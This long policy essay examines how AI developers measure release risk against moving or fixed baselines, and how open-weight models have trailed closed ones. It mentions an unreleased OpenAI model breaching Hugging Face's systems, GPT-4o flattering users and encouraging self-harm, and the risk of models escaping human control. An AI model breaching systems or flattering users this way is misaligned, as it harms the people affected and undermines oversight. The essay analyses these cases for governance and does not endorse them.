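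None of the experiments described here followed the same people over years while a weapon near the edge of a prohibition became more common. Such a study could use the Iran scenario, which researchers used in both 2015 and 2024. We cannot compare those two surveys directly, because the researchers recruited people differently and Slovic and colleagues changed the troop losses in the scenario. Researchers would need to ask the same panel the same questions at regular intervals, starting before a government fields a new low-yield warhead and continuing long afterwards. A second panel in a country with little news about the weapon would help separate the weapon's effect from that of wars, elections and changing generations. The study would take perhaps twenty years, and a version about tear gas would have to begin before the next war in which soldiers use it.

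## Company policies: measuring risk against models already released

Several leading AI companies have policies that let them compare a new model's risk with that of models other developers have already released. This comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline, rather than total risk. If the addition is small, the company may consider the release acceptable even when the total is high. A company that always reasons this way can miss a gradual rise in total risk, because it compares each model only with those already released. For any single release, though, the reasoning is often correct.

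### When a small addition is a good reason

Suppose a new model can help a beginner write a certain kind of computer virus, and a rival's model already gives equally good help to anyone who asks. If the developer withholds its model, the beginner will use the rival's, so the chance of harm will barely change, and people who wanted the new model for honest work will go without it.

Marginal risk is also much easier to measure than total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, explains that total risk can't be estimated reliably because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. To measure marginal risk, researchers can give some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, and see how much further the first group gets with a task. The brief accepts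 marginal risk as a generally sensible measure and notes that the nuclear and transport industries use it too.

The result depends on the baseline, which can be human experts, the technology of some past year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues object mainly to comparisons with a competitor's model, which they consider unusual outside AI. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, so the standard rises as technology improves.

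### Fixed and moving baselines

A paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divides the possible baselines into two kinds. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. The label is loose, since ChatGPT already existed in 2023, but the fixed date is what matters. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it moves whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one.

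A fixed baseline shows the whole rise in risk since a chosen date, while a moving baseline resets after every release. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which they used, and warned that each model could look safe while the combined risk became unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*.

An invented example shows how far apart the two baselines can get. Ten companies release models one after another, and each model raises the risk of some disaster by 5% relative to the level just before its release. Every company applies the same test, which blocks any release that adds more than 10%. All ten models pass, and the total rise is

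$$(1.05)^{10} - 1 \approx 0.63,$$

or about 63%. If the companies had measured the rise from the level before the first release, the same 10% limit would have blocked the second model, which takes the total to 10.25%. Even a much looser fixed limit of 50% would have blocked the ninth.

The steps need not be equal. The table applies the 10% limit to several invented sequences. It assumes that companies go ahead with every release, so the total keeps growing even after a failed test.

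| Risk added by each release | Total rise after ten | First failure, moving baseline | First failure, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% each time | 63% | None | Second release |
| 1% five times, then 9% five times | 62% | None | Sixth release |
| 2% each time | 22% | None | Fifth release |
| Nothing nine times, then 15% | 15% | Tenth release | Tenth release |
| 6% twice, then nothing | 12% | None | Second release and all later ones |

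The moving test works well against a single large jump but badly against small steps, so a developer can exploit it by releasing a model in stages. An improvement of nearly 16% would fail if released all at once but would pass as three successive steps of 5%.

The last row of the table shows the weakness of the fixed test. After the second release, the total is above the limit, so the fixed test blocks eight further models that add no risk, which makes no one safer. If every release really added nothing, the total would never rise and neither test would block any model. But evaluators can't measure risk to within a percentage point or two. A model that seems to add nothing may add 2%, and ten models that each add 2% would raise the total by 22%.

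### What the safety frameworks allow

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, which describes the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities require. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organizations had published one by October 2025, and that at least six of the frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors. The count includes implicit references. For example, Amazon's framework compares a model with "publicly available research or existing tools", which may include other companies' models.

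OpenAI's original 2023 framework had no clause about competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added one. If another developer releases a model that reaches either of the framework's two levels of dangerous capability, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for the same capability. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

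OpenAI's competitor clause allows weaker safeguards but still requires some. It is therefore narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. Competitors' releases can also influence ordinary decisions through a less conspicuous provision. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not apply the competitor clause's conditions to this review, so a rival's release could affect an approval without any public announcement.

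The same framework also contains a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with those tools. OpenAI therefore uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but lets a moving one influence how much protection it needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes this arrangement for making the risk OpenAI will tolerate depend on other companies, and argues that OpenAI should instead decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and set its safeguards accordingly.

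OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, keeps the 2021 baseline. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had expected to update that framework before any model reached the Critical level. But in September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity while still linking to the April 2025 version of the framework. That version contains the competitor clause, which the rewrite could keep, narrow or drop.

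Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments. In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a much broader clause, which it kept in May 2025. If a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate.

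Anthropic reorganized its policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, but it has made separate commitments aimed at following them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

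Anthropic's earlier policy required it to keep its strict safeguards unless a competitor fell short, while under the new one the strictest safeguards depend on competitors' cooperation. The difference matters most for highly dangerous models. For a model that could replace the few specialists able to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. But under its own plan, it promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less dangerous models, applied to more kinds of request. Anthropic measures this capability against a world with only the best models of 2023, so it too combines a fixed baseline for danger with safeguards that depend partly on competitors.

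GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers it better for the company to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises it would not keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would be good evidence of threshold creep, especially if a company cited Anthropic.

Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction. Its first framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors. The February 2025 version warned that whether the company adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that sentence in September 2025, but the new version still describes some safeguards as much less valuable if only one company uses them. It also lets the company reduce its protection against theft of a model's weights if the model's capabilities are not meaningfully different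 from those of publicly available models with weaker protection.

Meta's February 2025 framework includes the comparison in its definition of critical risk. A model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Once another model can enable the same scenario, a new one may no longer count as critical, so Meta doesn't need a separate clause about competitors. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test.

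The changes to these documents resemble the last step of threshold creep, when the line is redrawn, but OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their exceptions in advance, for a situation they expected to face. As late as July 2026, Anthropic wrote that there had not yet been a case of the situation it feared, in which one developer paused for safety while others continued without strong safeguards.

### Why following a careless competitor can add risk

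Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained their clauses in any detail. Both argued that strict safeguards on their own models reduce the overall risk less once a competitor has made a dangerous capability available. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about cost and delay, although this reason doesn't appear in any of the frameworks.

A company that relies on this argument has to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well the competitor protects it. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied a higher level of protection without having determined whether the model needed it. A competitor's published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and the competitor may keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure also has reason to overestimate a rival's capabilities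 and underestimate the rival's safeguards, since both errors let the company relax its own safeguards.

Even a perfect comparison would not show that relaxing safeguards is harmless. The argument for relaxing them is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a determined criminal can switch to whichever model helps most. But Williams and colleagues point out that the criminal may not know about the riskier model or may find it hard to use. Relaxing the safeguards on a well-known model could then help people who would never have found an obscure one. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either alone.

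The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a second chatbot with the same flaw will harm more people unless its users have moved from the first. The same applies to models that might escape human control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

The brief describes two ways competitor clauses could erode standards across the industry. Standards could fall suddenly if one company abandoned its safeguards and others quickly followed to avoid a competitive disadvantage. They could also fall gradually if each company made a small, defensible reduction and nobody added up the total, as with the ten releases in the invented example.

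OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer offers some defense against a sudden erosion of safeguards. Two companies that both made this promise could not keep lowering their safeguards below each other's. But if a third company had almost no safeguards, both could drop nearly to its level, provided their other conditions were met.

A company whose model adds only a little to existing risk may also still be legally liable for harm. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who developed cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. No single mine made the difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable. Meta's test has the same difficulty with overlapping causes. If two models could each enable an attack, removing either one would not prevent it, so a strict reading of the test would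 classify neither as critical.

### What a fixed standard costs one company

The Frontier Model Forum presents the choice of baseline as a trade-off. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a developer whose competitors accept weaker safeguards, and the developer might be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards. It also ignores changes unrelated to AI, such as better defenses against cyberattacks, which could make a capability less dangerous than it was in 2021. A moving baseline can account for such changes, but it permits risk creep, and one irresponsible developer can shift it for everyone. All six companies whose clauses GovAI identified belong to the Forum, so its members have an interest in keeping the choice open, but the trade-off is still real.

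The strongest reply to critics of moving baselines is that a fixed baseline may seriously harm a careful developer while protecting no one. Suppose ten companies have equally dangerous models and one withdraws its model. Its customers and anyone planning an attack move to the other nine. Anthropic further argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It says this could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused.

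This argument assumes that the careful company does more good by continuing to compete than by dropping out, and the company making that judgment profits from competing. It also leaves out how one company's decisions influence others, which a test of what one release adds would not measure. A company that withdraws a model may persuade competitors or a government to act, while one that relaxes its safeguards gives competitors another reason to relax theirs.

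Companies have accepted some of these burdens anyway. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements were slowing its releases, and said it was pausing some training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI was therefore tightening its practices even though it had a clause that could have allowed it to relax them. Its immediate problem was that one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The clause offered little help with that, because a competitor's carelessness would not have made the breach less harmful.

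According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI also said that its pause in training had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards so that more careful companies would not be at a disadvantage, but did not specify how to enforce them.

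Common standards would remove much of the objection to a fixed baseline, because customers and attackers could not move to a less careful company. The Frontier Model Forum suggests something more modest: developers would promise to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. This would stop a company from falling below its competitors' standards, but it would not stop creep if the baseline were reset each year to match industry practice.

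A company could also report both measures. The increase since a fixed date would help governments decide whether the total had become too high, while the increase over existing models would show how much one company could achieve alone. The conference paper on baselines recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic's new Risk Reports partly do this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi says their aim is candor about the overall risk, even when a model adds little to what competitors have already done.

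### Why publishing weights needs a stricter comparison

Most of these clauses concern the safeguards around a model that the company still controls. If the company loosens a filter because a competitor has none, it can tighten the filter when the competitor improves its safeguards. It can't reverse the publication of weights, because copies would remain in circulation. A competitor's poorly protected closed model might therefore justify weaker filters on a similar closed model, but it could not justify publishing that model's weights.

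A new model should be compared with one that people can already download, that is about as capable and that is no harder to run. If such a model exists, publishing another may add very little risk. This is the most defensible use of a moving baseline, because nobody can withdraw the earlier model. But a new release is seldom an exact equivalent, and if it is slightly more capable, it permanently raises the baseline for the next release.

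The timing of an objection matters more when companies publish a model's weights. Suppose the ten models in the invented example are closed and, after the sixth release, governments decide that the total risk is too high. They could order the companies to restrict or withdraw the models. If the companies had published the weights, the rise of about 34% would be largely irreversible. The fixed test would have flagged the second release, when most of that increase was still avoidable.

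Some company frameworks distinguish publishing a model's weights from other kinds of release. OpenAI treats publishing weights as a major change that can require a new assessment, and its testers are supposed to fine-tune the model as an attacker might. Meta considers whether the planned release is closed, limited or open-weight when it assigns a risk level. Google DeepMind's security clause comes closer to treating publication as an ordinary choice, since it also allows lower security when the company judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

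Open models can also affect the safeguards on closed ones. Microsoft takes "currently available open-weights models" into account when it assesses how much a new model adds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to protect their weights from theft, according to Williams and colleagues, but it is less clear about other safeguards. The comparison makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download. It would be harder to defend for filters on a popular chatbot, since many of its users would never install a model of their own.

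DeepSeek's red lines for publishing weights will work like a fixed baseline only if the company keeps them when competitors publish more capable models.

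## Release records: what developers have published as capability rose

Developers had been giving away powerful models for years before DeepSeek set conditions for publishing its most capable models in December 2026. Those releases count as threshold creep only if there was a limit for them to move. The best candidate is informal. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) described American companies as converging on an "unspoken consensus" to publish weaker models and keep their best ones closed.

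This limit is relative, like the moving baselines in company safety policies. If every developer respected it, nobody would publish the world's most capable model, but any given capability would still become public once closed models were far enough ahead.

Some developers did not keep even to this limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), part of a comparison of company safety practices, recorded that the Chinese developer Z.ai had published its best model, GLM-4.6, while Alibaba had kept its best model closed and published the weaker Qwen3 family. Neither company's published models had safeguards designed to withstand tampering.

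Publishing weights was also the older practice. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, points out that researchers shared the weights of the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012 and that OpenAI published those of its first GPT model in 2018. A norm against publication would have had to develop from exceptions to this practice.

### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

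OpenAI made the best-known early exception in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. The company's worries included spam and racist output, according to RedMonk. OpenAI published a small version first, then larger ones, and the full weights after nine months, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It never named a level of capability that would make a model too dangerous to publish. The next year it kept GPT-3 closed and sold access to it.

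Meta became the leading American publisher of weights. It offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, but the weights leaked, and that July Meta published Llama 2 and allowed most commercial uses. AI Frontiers quotes Meta's argument that open models let it "control our own destiny". By 2025 Meta had a safety framework with defined risk levels, but Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment against it for the most advanced models Meta published that year, so outsiders could not tell whether Meta had respected its own limit.

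DeepSeek published the weights of a strong general model at the end of 2024. In January 2025 it published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. The market value of the chipmaker Nvidia then briefly fell by more than half a trillion dollars. AI Frontiers credits R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with reviving American interest in open models.

OpenAI returned to publishing language-model weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss, after delaying the release for more safety tests. Its researchers expected that someone would retrain the model to cause harm, so they tried it themselves. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises. The paper's conference abstract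 reports that the retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's High level of dangerous capability.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the test methods and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI said it had adopted nine, and METR believed OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. One of those six called for more checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test. METR thought this test was especially important in deciding whether the model counted as High, because results had already exceeded the baselines on three of the four biology tests.

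OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues later objected, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that this reasoning depended on "a moving target" and had no external oversight. OpenAI's comparison was still plausible. The larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 on an index of general capability from the research institute Epoch AI, while an Alibaba model published eleven days earlier scores 145.8. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published more models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

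### The releases of 2026

In 2026 the strongest open models came mostly from China. The Beijing company Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January, K2.6 in April and the much larger K3 in July. RedMonk considered K3 comparable, on one index, to the leading closed models of a few months earlier. Moonshot gave K3 a more restrictive license than its predecessor. Alibaba opened two versions of its previously closed Qwen 3.8-Max. The smaller has a standard open-source license, while the larger has a license that limits commercial use.

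Z.ai's releases are more informative because the company explained them. It published GLM-5.2 in June and promised "technical access without borders", as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model at its release, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

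Two months later, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of the model's successor, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners would get access first, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. The company argued that a world with open "attack surfaces" also needed "an open shield". It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were public.

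Z.ai then published the weights. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 exploitation tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai apparently never said what test result would have led it to withhold the model. The delay was also close to the usual wait for Chinese weights, which RedMonk puts at 10 to 14 days. Still, it was a real precaution because it gave defenders a short head start.

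Meta meanwhile became more restrictive. It never published Llama Behemoth, the largest model in its previous series, and had begun to cite "novel safety concerns" about its most capable systems. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, calling it "not suitable for open sourcing". In early August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model trained to imitate Spark, with an open-source license and weights "coming soon". By early September it had announced a newer version, also with weights to follow, but had not published the weights for either.

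| Model | What the developer did | Stated reason | Capability limit named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Withheld the full weights for nine months | Fear of spam and offensive text | None |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Published after misuse tests | Not substantially more dangerous than existing models | OpenAI's High level |
| GLM-5.2 (2026) | Published | Access without borders | None known |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Delayed two weeks, then published | Safety tests first, then help for defenders | None known |
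| Muse Spark (2026) | Kept closed | "Not suitable for open sourcing" | None known |
| Muse Glimmer (2026) | Promised weights, still unpublished in early September | None known | None known |

### How a steady lag carries open models past any limit

Several groups have measured how long open models take to match closed ones.

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
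| Lambert, February 2026 | General capability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the general gap widened slightly between the first measurement and May. In May the gap was eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

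The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. A harder test required a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best when it was released.

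AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, so on its tests open models were catching up. It treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer network tests and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not follow a long plan. It also thought it could have got slightly better results from the open models with more effort.

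Benchmarks may also make open models look closer to the leading models than they are. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argued that developers can tune models to do well on public tests, and that the leading American companies better understand which abilities matter. His view carries some weight because he builds open models and is one of their keenest advocates. He expected the gap to settle at six to nine months.

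For a fixed limit, the exact length of the lag matters less than whether it stays roughly constant. Let $C(t)$ be the capability of the best closed model at time $t$, and let $L$ be the lag. The best open model then has capability

$$O(t) = C(t-L).$$

If closed models reach some dangerous level at time $T$ and open models lag by $L$, open models reach that level at $T+L$, however high it is. A longer lag only delays this. It can happen without any developer making a dramatic release, as five models from Epoch AI's table show.

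| Open model | Released | Index score | Rise over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.2 | |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

Each step was smaller than four points, but together they added more than nine, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some of the smaller steps could be measurement error, but the total rise probably isn't, because Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the first and last models do not overlap.

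Hacking is the next test of this pattern. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in hacking capability, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models lagged by six or seven months, equally capable weights would be online around October or November. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump. If they did not, the lag would grow, and governments would have more time to decide whether such weights should be public.

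### How few developers test for the risks of open weights

A limit on capability works only if someone measures capability before publication. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organization RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

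Open models need different tests because users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have already shared thousands of models altered in this way, and that users can also switch off any filters supplied with a model. A test showing that the original model refuses dangerous requests therefore reveals little about how it will behave in public use. AISI found that even the original V4-Pro usually complied when the same request was repeated a few times.

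The RAND review proposed these standards after the models were released, so the developers it covered did not break any promise by failing them. But the result makes it hard to believe that developers were collectively observing a limit based on dangerous capability, because most had not run the kind of tests needed to detect when they had reached one.

### Signs of creep and other explanations

The clearest case of creep would be a developer that announced a limit, reached it and then raised it. None of the developers here did this, mostly because so few announced a limit. But OpenAI's practice did shift. It kept GPT-4 closed in 2023 and two years later published gpt-oss, which scores about 15 points higher on Epoch AI's index. By then other companies had published stronger models, so OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss added little risk.

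Some developers also became more careful. Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek then adopted formal conditions for publication in December. It is too early to tell whether the policy will lead DeepSeek to withhold a model it would otherwise have published.

If thresholds are creeping, objections should also fade as releases become familiar. American legislators were alarmed by the first Llama model and by DeepSeek-R1. The official reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 was, if anything, stronger. Less than a week after the model's release, the US Treasury secretary and the White House science adviser raised the possibility of sanctions and of banning American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive posted a letter arguing against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies, including OpenAI and Google, had signed it by the end of the week.

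The administration did not carry out the threat. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that by October it had not put the models' developers on its trade blacklist. In November it limited China's remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The limits may slow the training of new models but do not stop anyone from publishing them. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* described a milder plan to make companies reveal which Chinese models they use.

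Most of this concern was about China, not about publishing weights. Officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models and worried that American businesses would come to depend on Chinese ones. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November House of Representatives report that recommended the United States build up its own open models. A government that believed in a norm against releasing dangerous weights would object to their release by any country.

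American review rules also focus less on open models. An order President Trump signed in June lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before their release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cited unnamed people who knew of the plan, the White House then drew up a testing framework that covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Submission is voluntary, and American open-weight models could be included later after a leap in capability. The European Union's code of practice is broader, since its advice on pre-release safety measures applies to both open and closed models.

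OpenAI's defense of gpt-oss is the clearest example of a developer using earlier releases as a precedent. Z.ai instead defended GLM-5.3 by emphasizing its value to people who protect computer systems. Its defense would have been better evidence of threshold creep if it had argued that Kimi K3 already posed the same danger.

A second explanation is that early fears proved excessive. That is largely true of GPT-2, but the evidence on hacking is mixed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 exploitation tasks, and it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. The article suggests from these results that the alarm may exceed the threat.

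Kimi K3's failure gives little reason to think GLM-5.3 is safe, because GLM-5.3 scored much higher on the same set of tasks in Z.ai's tests. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that such open models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product, but later evidence gave his warning some support. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 per release, and the victim had to click only once.

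Commercial and national competition explains more of the timing. Meta became more restrictive about releases as its models became more valuable, and RedMonk thinks business reasons now account for more delays than safety reviews do. The head of Amazon's cloud business said, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Chinese developers can afford to give more away partly because a state investment fund of about $8 billion helps support them.

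Licenses can help tell the motives apart. The restrictions on Alibaba's largest open model can stop a rival from selling it as a service, but criminals will ignore them, so the restrictions protect revenue and do almost nothing for safety. Z.ai gained no obvious revenue from giving security partners early access to GLM-5.3, so safety is a more believable motive there.

### The case for publishing

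CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a review from a Georgetown University research center, found that scientists who used closed models almost always only sent them prompts and studied the answers. Most studies that retrained a model or examined its inner workings needed its weights. Open weights also help safety research. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1 with letting independent researchers study a model close to the best available, and AISI depends on open weights for some of its work.

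Open models also give users more control. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and the developer cannot later change or withdraw the hospital's copy. AI Frontiers reported that by August 2025 programmers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen. Open models can also cost less to use. AISI estimated that one long run of its network test cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

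The most persuasive example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use closed American models to investigate, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. A rule keeping such models private would have left Hugging Face with worse tools and would not have stopped the attack, which came from a closed model.

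The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the same tools could fend off millions more attacks. One critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated, saying that a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can update its defenses. The Firefox result supports him, because those attacks depended on the delay between writing a fix and delivering it. But the delay shrinks if defenders use the same models to write and test fixes faster, so the balance between attackers and defenders could differ between kinds of software.

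AI Frontiers argues that governments should restrict open models only when they have confident evidence of serious harm, and that withholding them would leave everyone dependent on a few large companies. The article appeared a year before GLM-5.3, when its claim that the best models gave criminals little advantage was fair. Even then, it accepted that governments might require outside testing before release. Such a requirement would fill the gap that the RAND review found, without a ban.

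Developers might also be able to publish a model that lacks particular dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed texts on biological threats from a model's training data, and the model knew much less about those threats as a result. The method did not work when researchers tried it on gpt-oss. It may also be of little use against hacking, because people learn to attack and defend computers from much the same material.

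### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

AI capability rises gradually, and no event as recognizable as a nuclear explosion marks the point at which a model becomes too capable to publish. Different tests also give different results. In Z.ai's comparison, GLM-5.3 beat every closed model at finding known flaws but was far behind the best at exploiting them, so two honest developers could disagree about whether it had reached that point.

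Publishing a model also differs from using a weapon. A soldier who drops a gas grenade into a trench intends to affect the people inside, while a developer usually hopes people will use its model for legitimate purposes. This difference weakens the moral comparison and makes disgust unlikely to restrain releases. Any harm comes later and from strangers, so the public may never connect it with a particular release.

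Releasing open weights is closer to transferring weapons, which the Chemical Weapons Convention also bans, than to using them. But a government that transfers weapons can choose its customers and count what it ships. Z.ai recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month and has no reliable way of knowing what the downloaders did next. Most soldiers are also safer if nine armies out of ten refrain from using gas, but a single publisher can supply everyone with a model even if all other developers refrain.

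The greatest difference is that nobody can undo an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's decisions from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people were soon downloading more than three million times a month.

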